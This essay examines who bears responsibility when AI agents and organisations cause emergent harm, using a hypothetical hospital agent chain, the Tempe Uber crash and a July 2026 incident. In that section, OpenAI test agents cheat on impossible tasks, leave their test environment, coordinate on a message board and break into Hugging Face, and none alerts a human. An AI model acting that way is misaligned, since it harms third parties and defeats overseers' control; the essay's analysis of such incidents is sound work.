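Suppose the hospital buys an AI agent from X to arrange medicines for patients going home. On a Wednesday, X's agent finds 30 patients whose blood thinners will run out on Friday morning. It selects a pharmacy agent that Y built and orders delivery for Friday. Y's agent packs the medicines and selects Z's courier agent, which groups Friday's deliveries to use fewer vans and schedules them for the evening. All 30 patients miss a dose. Three develop clots, which cost the hospital €90,000 to treat. Each agent worked as its maker's manual describes, and no person chose the combination of agents.

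The patients might start with a product liability claim. In American law, a company that supplies a sound component is usually not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product, so the assembler is the natural defendant. Y and Z would say that their agents were sound components. X would say that it never assembled anything, because its agent picked Y's during the task. Y's agent also picked Z's, so Y may be an assembler too. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine assumes fixed parts chosen in advance by somebody.

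The new European rules handle this somewhat better because they cover parts that connect to a product as well as parts inside it, if the manufacturer supplied them or agreed to the connection. X sold an agent meant to find and use other agents, so a court could reasonably say that X had agreed in advance to that agent's choices. It is less clear that X had also agreed to the choices of Y's agent.

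The hospital can't use those rules, but it might try the rule for employers. It would need to identify someone who authorised the agents' acts. The hospital authorised X's agent to arrange medicines, but it may never have heard of Y or Z. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks when an AI agent may delegate work to other agents. He also warns that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as monitoring, may fail with systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

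Diamantis's test would work without a human employee. X, Y and Z each control and profit from their own agents, so each agent's acts would count as its maker's. But the hospital would still have no wrongful act to attribute to them, because asking for delivery on Friday, packing medicine and filling a van efficiently are not misconduct. Diamantis noted the same weakness in the rule for human employees.

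Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a similar problem in copyright law. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The request is too general to make the user a direct infringer. The user does not know about the copying and cannot supervise it, so the rules on helping or overseeing an infringer don't apply either. The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses.

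The remaining option is to sue X, Y and Z as joint wrongdoers, whose separate faults contributed to one loss. All three pass the NESS test, because the patients would not have missed their dose if any one of the agents had behaved differently. AB 316 would stop each company from saying its agent acted on its own, but each could still blame the other two. To decide between them, the court would need to know what the agents told one another. Srinivasan says such exchanges are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, which leaves the court no basis for dividing the fault.

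Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because a log is useless if nobody can connect the agent to a company. Parts of this technology exist. The OpenTelemetry project, for example, has published conventions for tracing what agents do, and the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. But Srinivasan finds that no law makes companies use this technology.

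The table shows how much a complete log would help in the case of the blood thinners.

| What the log shows | Who was probably at fault |
|---|---|
| The hospital gave a deadline of 8 a.m., but X's agent asked only for "Friday" | X |
| X's agent passed on the deadline, but Y's agent left it out | Y |
| The deadline reached Z's agent, which ignored it | Z |
| The hospital never entered the time when supplies would run out | The hospital, and perhaps X if its agent should have asked |
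| Nobody set a deadline, and every agent followed its manual | Unclear |

Traceability would settle most of these cases, but in the last row it would only prove that the harm came from the interaction. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a court could then map the people, firms and AI systems in a causal graph and examine how each system was built. An agent's goals would be evidence of what its makers and users intended, its ability to predict results would be evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety features would be evidence of how much care they took. Y, for instance, may have built a pharmacy agent that never asks when a patient needs her next dose. If a careful pharmacy would ask, Y was negligent even though its agent followed the manual.

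Even if all three companies are at fault, somebody has to decide who covers the share of a company that can't pay. Suppose the hospital loses €90,000, a court assigns 50% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z, and Z is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the hospital recovers €45,000 from X and €27,000 from Y, and loses the remaining €18,000. If each is liable for the whole loss, the hospital can collect all €90,000 from X. X can then recover €27,000 from Y, but it may have to bear Z's share itself, which would bring its total to €63,000.

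Srinivasan mentions both arrangements, and also a presumption that the developer of the agent that organised the work is mainly responsible unless that developer shows otherwise. The presumption would give the hospital an obvious company to sue. It would also encourage X to let its agent use only agents whose makers keep records and carry insurance. But Y's agent also organised part of the work, and X could put its agent in a subsidiary with no assets. So the presumption would need a rule for long chains of agents and a requirement that the organising agent's developer be able to pay.

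Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because the receiver could have refused. His argument relies on Promise Theory, an account of how independent agents cooperate. On this view, X's agent was responsible for accepting what Y's agent offered, the owner of X's agent answers for that agent, and the hospital has the final responsibility for using the chain at all. This may give users a reason to be careful. But the hospital could hardly refuse services it didn't know about, and the patients, further downstream, had nothing to refuse because the delivery had not arrived.

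If nobody in the chain was careless, the hospital and the patients may need a source of money that doesn't depend on fault. Beckers and Teubner's fund would be one. The panel that Keith reports on discussed compulsory insurance, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which sets insurance and liability rules for American nuclear power. Experts there thought insurers would struggle to set a price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. If many hospitals' agents dropped deadlines in the same way, an insurer could face all their claims at once.

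## What happens to the people inside when the system is blamed

Suppose a court finds the hospital itself at fault for the January discharges and fines it €10 million. The verdict doesn't determine who will end up with less money, whether any nurse owes a patient an apology, or whether the three committee members should keep their jobs. Unless somebody decides who will bear the fine, the hospital's next budget will determine that by default.

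### Dividing a fine of €10 million

Suppose the hospital belongs to shareholders and charges its patients. The figures here are invented. If nobody plans for the fine, the hospital might cover it with €4 million from higher charges, €2 million from a staff pay freeze and €4 million from a lower dividend, and the managers who chose the program would lose nothing.

The hospital could instead divide the fine by fault. Say the investigator attributes 30% of the fault to managers, including the committee, and 5% to staff who never checked the program's advice. The other 65% is the hospital's own fault, which she could not trace to any member. This rule cannot divide that part among the members, so the shareholders bear it through lower profits. A handful of managers probably couldn't pay their €3 million share, so the shareholders or an insurer would cover some of it.

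Dividing the penalty by role means setting each job's share in advance. The managers' contracts might put €2 million of their pay at risk whenever a court convicts the hospital, and the shareholders would pay the rest because they take the profits in good years. That would give managers a reason to ask about winter before approving anything. It would also take money from a director who arrived in February. Porter and colleagues regard punishing someone merely for holding a role as scapegoating. That objection is weaker if the director accepted the risk in return for her salary and nobody treats the deduction as a finding of guilt.

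Dividing by benefit makes people pay in proportion to what they gained. If the program earned the hospital an extra €5 million, of which €3.5 million went to shareholders, €0.5 million to managers, €0.25 million to staff and €0.75 million to patients through lower charges, each group would pay twice its gain. The hospital would have to exempt the 40 injured patients, who would otherwise help pay for their own injuries. A shareholder who sold in January would keep her gain, and the buyer would have to pay instead.

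| Rule (€ million) | Managers | Staff | Shareholders | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fault | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Role | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Benefit | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 |

Shareholders pay most under all three rules, though they knew least about the wards. This is tolerable because a smaller dividend, unlike dismissal, does not imply that someone did wrong. The hospital should therefore dismiss people only for their own fault, even if it divides the money by role. A public hospital has no shareholders, so most of its fine would fall on taxpayers or on patients waiting for treatment. That is a good reason to prefer other remedies there, such as an order to change how the hospital discharges patients.

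### Blaming the nearest operator

Even before anyone divides a fine, an investigation can also go wrong by putting nearly all the blame on the person closest to the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

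One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that "human error" in such accounts nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's.

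Certification rules can build in a bias toward blaming the human operator. American regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. Newspapers blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses. Elish notes that the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could detect the malfunction only from their patients' complaints of pain. She expects operators to become crumple zones mostly after sudden, widely publicised accidents in which they seem to have had a chance to step in.

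### The test-car death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one, and its designers had ruled out emergency braking just to soften a collision. Vasquez, who had been looking down for about five seconds, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

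The NTSB named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The division had also removed the second employee from each car, and it filmed its drivers but rarely checked whether they followed its procedures. The NTSB called long spells of distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and found that the division had done too little about it. The agency's chairman called the collision "the last link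 of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence on July 28, 2023, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation for endangerment. Her lawyer told the court that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when", according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road. Prosecutors said she had been watching a television show, while her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was looking at a work messaging program.

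It is unclear why Uber escaped charges. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had once worked with the company on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). The Yavapai County Attorney returned it with a letter in which she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Most rules for attributing crimes to firms require a single employee whose conduct amounted to a crime, and perhaps she could not find one. She also made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Federal law would have barred the family from using that report in a suit for damages, though by then they had settled with Uber.

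Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part, since she had a working brake pedal and could probably have prevented the death. But given what the NTSB found about complacency, some driver left alone for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself, with a camera that hardly anyone checked, would probably have looked away at the wrong moment sooner or later. Her inattention explains why this crash happened, but the company's decisions made a crash of this kind much more likely. It was reasonable to hold her responsible, but prosecuting only her is much harder to justify.

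An investigator can often recognise this error when her account ends with the last person to touch the controls and the only remedy is to retrain or dismiss that person. She should then find out how often other operators did the same thing without anyone getting hurt, and whether this operator had the time and information to act. At the hospital, such an account would end with the nurse who signed the discharge form.

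### Hiding the designers behind the whole

The opposite error is to blame the organisation in a way that protects the people who designed it. Limited liability can have this effect, because a company's owners can normally lose only what they invested. Suppose the supplier sold the bed program through a subsidiary that had passed €6 million in profits to its parent company and kept €1 million. If a court ordered the subsidiary to pay the patients €10 million, the patients would collect only €1 million, and the parent would ordinarily keep the €6 million.

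Limited liability is useful because few people would buy shares if a fine could cost them their homes. It protects people only as owners, so a manager who commits a wrong herself can still be liable for it. But emergent harms often happen without any individual committing a wrong.

Blaming "the system" can protect designers even without help from the law. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advised people investigating patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because it is associated with blame and liability. The advice has a sensible purpose, because staff who fear punishment hide their mistakes. But Porter and colleagues argue that investigators who cannot talk about causes will not understand how patients were hurt.

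This error appears in findings that describe decisions but leave out who made them. "The hospital adopted the program after a summer trial" is true, but it omits which office settled for a one-month trial and what that office had read. Another warning sign is a recommendation addressed to the whole organisation, with no named office or deadline. If the findings attribute everything to "culture", the investigator should ask who set the targets and who could have changed them.

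Both errors may have occurred in Tempe. The NTSB attributed the removal of the second employee to Uber's self-driving division. This was proper because the agency's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The criminal case then dealt with the driver. Neither process produced a public finding on whether the managers who left her alone in the car were at fault.

### How people divide blame in experiments

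Jurors, journalists and managers mostly divide blame by intuition. Researchers have tested how people do this, and the older results conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Awad and co-authors, in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when it and the human driver both made mistakes. It also cites Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

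What happens to the people inside depends partly on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated the blame each deserved separately, from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. The first three rows of the table come from a study of about 160 people, each of whom read one version of the story, and the last two rows come from a study of another 160. The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps.

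| What happened in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| The person asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| The AI told the person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The AI asked for money and the person chose hacking | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

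When either a person or an AI chose hacking and the other had asked only for money, participants put more blame on the one that chose hacking. They still rated a person's blame for that choice at 94 and an AI's at 74. This difference need not be a bias if, as many philosophers think, AI systems lack moral understanding.

Carro and Lagnado also told a new group the story in which the user asks only for money, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, which is harder to defend because the user had done exactly the same thing. In a further study, they added a developer who had skipped safety tests. This also lowered the ratings of the user, who in this version had left the AI unsupervised, but barely changed the ratings of the AI. The groups compared were recruited for different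 studies, so differences among the participants may explain part of the change. Still, investigators should be careful how they list a system's parts, since a longer list may make a person look less guilty.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign a machine's share of the blame when it cannot be legally at fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four incidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

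Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) at first assigned some fault to the AI. These jurors and a few others made 97 such judgments in total. In 71 of the 97 (73%), the juror moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user when dividing the fault again.

That figure includes jurors who scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. Three jurors began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the whole 15% to the deployer. Another chose 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user, which keeps the original proportions. The third chose 25%, 30% and 45%, which reduced the deployer's share and raised the victim's. Where the law deducts the victim's share from the compensation, the third juror's change would cut the payment for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000. Nguyen and colleagues could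 calculate shifts beyond proportional rescaling for 95 judgments, and found them in 26 (27%). The study had no comparison group that answered twice while keeping the option of blaming the AI, so some of the changes may have come from jurors reconsidering their first answers.

Courts already have a way to prevent this with human employees. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two and held the employer liable for 64%. A court could add an AI system's share to its deployer's in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues describe this option but don't commit to it.

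Experiments like these can help predict where jurors are likely to go wrong, but they can't establish what anyone deserves, because there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with. They can show that ratings are inconsistent. If participants blame a user more when the story describes one machine than when it describes two, or the reverse, at least one of the ratings is probably mistaken, though the experiment can't show which.

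People also seem better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault, which is a reason to trust a jury's order of blame more than its percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors which parties had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it. A party who met more of these conditions than another received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if shares were assigned by random shuffling. Parties who met exactly the same conditions received shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% by chance.

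These studies also differ from the Tempe case. In both, the user was separate from the company behind the AI, whereas Vasquez worked for Uber. Participants were given short, settled accounts of events, but in Vasquez's case even what she had been looking at was in dispute.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Injured people can get some of what they want without anyone being found at fault. The director who arrived in February could meet the 40 patients, explain what happened, pay for their treatment and promise to answer personally if it happens again. Unlike Kiener's lorry driver, she had no part in the harm, so her responsibility comes mostly from her job and her decision to accept it. If she makes the promise, the patients can hold her to it.

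Relying on someone to take responsibility voluntarily is an unreliable remedy, because that person might refuse or the wrong person might volunteer. A nurse who feels terrible about one patient could offer to take the blame, and a hospital that accepted would be making her a moral crumple zone, even though she consented. Senior people can announce that they take full responsibility and lose nothing by it. Patients can judge such an announcement by what the speaker has taken on, such as a personal loss, a task with a deadline, or a date by which she will resign if nothing has changed.

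Taking responsibility also can't cancel somebody else's fault. If the committee had ignored a warning about winter, a generous apology from the new director would not change that, and the patients could still reasonably want the committee to admit it.

### Duties scaled to power and benefit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a forward-looking account of responsibility for injustices such as sweatshop labour, which many people contribute to by following accepted rules. She held that everyone who contributes to such an injustice shares a duty to work with others to change the process that produces it. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others. Young did not mean this as a form of blame. Kuilman makes a similar proposal for harms that arise from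 the whole system around autonomous machines, and would hold responsible whoever has gained the most power, influence and privilege from that system.

At the hospital, the supplier, which can change the cut-off, and the senior managers, who can postpone operations, would have the largest duties. Both gained from the program. Nurses have less power individually, but they could report problems together. On Young's account, the patients also share the duty because they have a strong interest in change. They might only have to tell the hospital what happened to them after they went home.

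Uber's response to the Tempe crash gives this approach some support. According to the NTSB, the company's self-driving division put a second employee back in its cars, began to monitor drivers' attention in real time, kept the Volvo's emergency braking available and planned a proper safety management system. It made these changes although no court had found the company guilty. Fear of further bad publicity may also have contributed.

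Arizona shows what can happen without such pressure. The state could have required every company to explain how it would keep drivers attentive before letting it test cars on public roads. More than a year and a half after the crash, the NTSB found that the state still had no approval process focused on safety and had done nothing to develop one. If duty were proportional to power, Arizona would have to do a great deal. If it does nothing, critics can repeat that it has the duty, but sooner or later they will want to blame the state for neglecting it.

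Scaling duties to power and benefit also misses the faults of people who have little of either. Vasquez earned a wage and had no say in how Uber ran its tests, so her duty to reform them would have been tiny, but she was still supposed to be watching the road. The approach works better for deciding who should fix the hospital's discharge system than for deciding who did wrong in January.

It could, however, make blame easier to assign the next time. Suppose the hospital names an overseer, as Thompson proposes, and gives her monthly figures on patients who had to come back and the power to suspend the program. If she sees those figures rise the following January and leaves the program running, the investigator will find someone with the knowledge and control that no one had the first time.

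## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents as a test case

At the hospital, the program only gave advice and a nurse carried out every discharge. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. The agents had divided up the work, appointed coordinators and made rules for one another. They are the best candidate so far for a group of machines that has behaved like an organisation, so an investigator can test them in the same way as the hospital.

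### What the agents did

Most of the public evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. From July 7, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another.

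Between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Agents left their test environment, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they thought an automated grader would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, and they hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

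The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget for working on it. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, whose recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents, including two called JAN183411 and LILY, coordinated the attack and assigned agents to different "lanes"; the successor did not lead it.

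The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a step, and some resources had an "owner". In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and put its copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well in other cases. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead.

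Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments that could show the others how the grading worked. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to take part and wrote, "We should obey collective," but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and KAM1196A apparently gave in. But the agent that had first proposed one of these experiments called off its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too high.

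Very few agents refused. One considered the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it had no right to. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried.

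### The limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

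The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them far too long for a person to read, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how well the attacking agents coordinated. This seriously limits what the analysis can show about whether those agents acted as one, because coordination is the main evidence that they did.

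An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what caused its behaviour, so *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) treats remarks such as "We should obey collective" only as records of the reasons an agent gave.

### Whether the agents formed one agent

The agents shared representations of their surroundings. They posted their findings on the board, and newcomers relied on them. One of these, a mistaken belief about the grader, guided the work of hundreds of agents for days. The agents also shared the goal of passing tasks they could not solve honestly. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

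Good results don't require a group agent, though. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) asked Christian List in October whether the year's incidents were early signs of group agency or still the work of collections of individual agents. List began by discussing how pooling many judgements can improve on the individual ones. He described a study that invented a student who gave the class's most common answer to every multiple-choice question, and who did much better than the real students did on average. List also said that a crowd is not a group agent. The invented student has no goals and takes no actions, so the agents' achievements don't by themselves show that they formed a group agent.

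On July 11, the agents behaved partly like a crowd. After one of them reported a breakthrough, hundreds dropped other projects, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack. This shift is what we would expect from either a single actor or hundreds of separate actors who had all read the same news. An AI system classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping others. Most therefore had their own reasons to join.

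This explanation fits less well for the agents that risked their tasks, since people running from the rain don't stay out in it to keep others dry. But many of these agents thought they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they were giving up little. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that what it stood to lose was "maybe already near zero".

The behavioural test of Jørgensen and colleagues is whether treating a group as a single actor correctly predicts how it responds to changes. Two changes in July allow a rough check. When the agent that started the board was running out of budget, its successor took over its projects, much as a firm replaces a manager. But early on July 12 many agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and the attack lost momentum. A well-organised group would have replaced them. By then, though,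 the attack had produced little of use, so a single actor might have lost interest too.

The group's membership kept changing. Agents could join by posting a message, and they left when their budgets ran out or something shut them down. An agent's name didn't prove who it was, and on July 13 one agent impersonated another by accident. At least 19 agents set up digital signatures to prove who had written their messages. No vote or rule decided what all 1,200 agents would do. The attack spread as one agent after another read about it and joined in.

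Pettit requires a group agent to notice and resolve conflicts among its judgements. The few agents looking after the missing file did something like this, with an owner, a precedent and a chance to object. They are a better candidate for a group agent than all 1,200 agents together, which had no way to settle disagreements about what they were all doing.

### Whether the group could answer for the attack

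Even if an investigator decides that the 1,200 agents were one agent, she still has to ask whether it could deserve blame. The vetoed email is the best evidence that it could, because an ethical objection changed what an agent did. The veto also makes the other agents look worse, because if agents could object to emailing a dataset's owner, they had the means to recognize that breaking into a company's servers was wrong.

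However, the veto stopped only one agent from sending one email. Pettit's conditions require that the group's moral judgements can control what it does. Any agent could have posted a veto on the whole attack, but some agents ignored a HOLD, and it is doubtful that hundreds would have obeyed. The agent that considered the attack malicious stayed away. On Storrs-Fox's view, the group fails at an earlier point, because no people who could have supplied moral understanding took part on the board.

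Grinbaum calls the group "the Board" and argues that it had practical authority over its members. The agents created its rules and commitments through thousands of small exchanges, and later agents treated these as reasons to act, sometimes against their own interests. He places the Board between a statistical pattern and a corporate agent, but denies that it was a responsible person because its membership kept changing, it had no unified way of making decisions, and no institution could hold it to account.

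The lack of a decision procedure is the strongest of these reasons, because without one the group makes no judgement that it could be blamed for. People could make such a group accountable, at least in principle, by keeping it running and giving it something to lose. List raised the problem of accountability in his interview. A court can take a corporation's assets, but it is unclear what it could take from a group of AI agents. Many of the agents in this attack had stopped running before anyone outside knew who had attacked Hugging Face.

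Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon, because their leader fears that he alone will be punished for what they are about to do. Grinbaum thinks people will tell the story of the Board in a similar way, with a founding moment and a leader, although the records contain no such oath and the board's first message was a request for help. The successor that sent out so many assignments is an obvious candidate for leader, even though others coordinated the attack. Grinbaum also warns that once people blame the Board, they may look less closely at those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

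### The agents alone, or the agents with OpenAI

The investigator gets different answers if she draws the boundary around OpenAI, with its staff, tests and incentives as well as its agents.

| Question | The agents alone | OpenAI with its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did it keep track of the facts? | Yes, though it was wrong about the grader | Yes, but it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
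| What was its goal? | To pass the test | To find out how well its models could hack |
| Did it have a stable membership? | No | Yes |
| Could it make decisions as a whole? | Only small groups of agents could | Yes, it could start, pause and stop tests |
| Could it judge the attack and stop it? | Single agents could judge it but probably not stop it | Yes, if it had noticed in time |
| Can anyone make it answer? | No | Yes |

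The wider boundary also includes several of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally limit its models' hacking, for this kind of test. It started tens of thousands of agents at once, let some run for days and unknowingly gave many of them tasks they couldn't do. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they took instructions from one another so readily.

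OpenAI also had some warning. According to a presentation it gave later, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an internal service to fail. The company began a security investigation the next day, paused a number of evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the service and approved a restart on July 7. An investigator would want to know who approved the restart, and whether that person knew agents had been leaving messages for one another.

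Including OpenAI in the system does not make the attack the company's decision, since nobody there is known to have chosen it. The attack resembles the January discharges in the version of the hospital case where the committee disbanded after approving the program. OpenAI restarted the test, and the attack resulted from something it had left running. The company could therefore be to blame for carelessness without having hacked anyone deliberately.

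The published evidence may make the agents look more central to the attack than they were. The investigators agreed to leave out how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so their report follows the agents hour by hour but only outlines the company's decisions.

### An employee's break-in and an agent's

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been vicariously liable, however careful it had been. The law professor Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that this rule doesn't extend to an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties to others. The federal anti-hacking law covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that carelessness by OpenAI or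 its staff caused the damage.

Weil also considers what would happen if the law gave AI agents such duties. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Since the agents were pursuing a high score on OpenAI's test, Weil thinks the company would probably be liable for them. This is less clear for an agent that gave up its own task to help the others, because it was arguably acting outside its job, like the second bouncer. Diamantis's legal test would not depend on the agents' motives. OpenAI could monitor the agents and switch them off, and it ran the test for its own benefit, so their break-in would probably count as OpenAI's act.

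Weil proposes strict liability for developing the most advanced AI models. The law already applies strict liability to blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, which remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. OpenAI had written rules against this kind of conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test, and Weil argues that these precautions were not obviously careless. But he wrote within days of OpenAI's disclosure, before the public knew about the earlier message boards and the restart. Those facts make OpenAI look more careless, so the attack is now a weaker argument for strict liability than it seemed in July.

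Weil's argument about proof has held up better. The developer has most of the evidence, and nobody has settled what reasonable care means when testing such models. He would also require developers to carry insurance once they start using a model internally, because this attack happened in a test and not in a product. If an attack did little damage but could have caused a disaster too large to insure, he thinks courts should consider punitive damages based on that risk. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would adopt part of his approach. They would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, when its AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and no user or intermediary intended it or was careless.

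Other lawyers would rather rely on negligence. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, who says that judges and juries can apply an existing standard of care for product design. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because it would require OpenAI to have been at least reckless. He expects civil cases to be easier for later victims, since proving that such an attack was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Hugging Face would benefit less, because a court would judge OpenAI by what it should have known in early July.

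### The lawsuits so far

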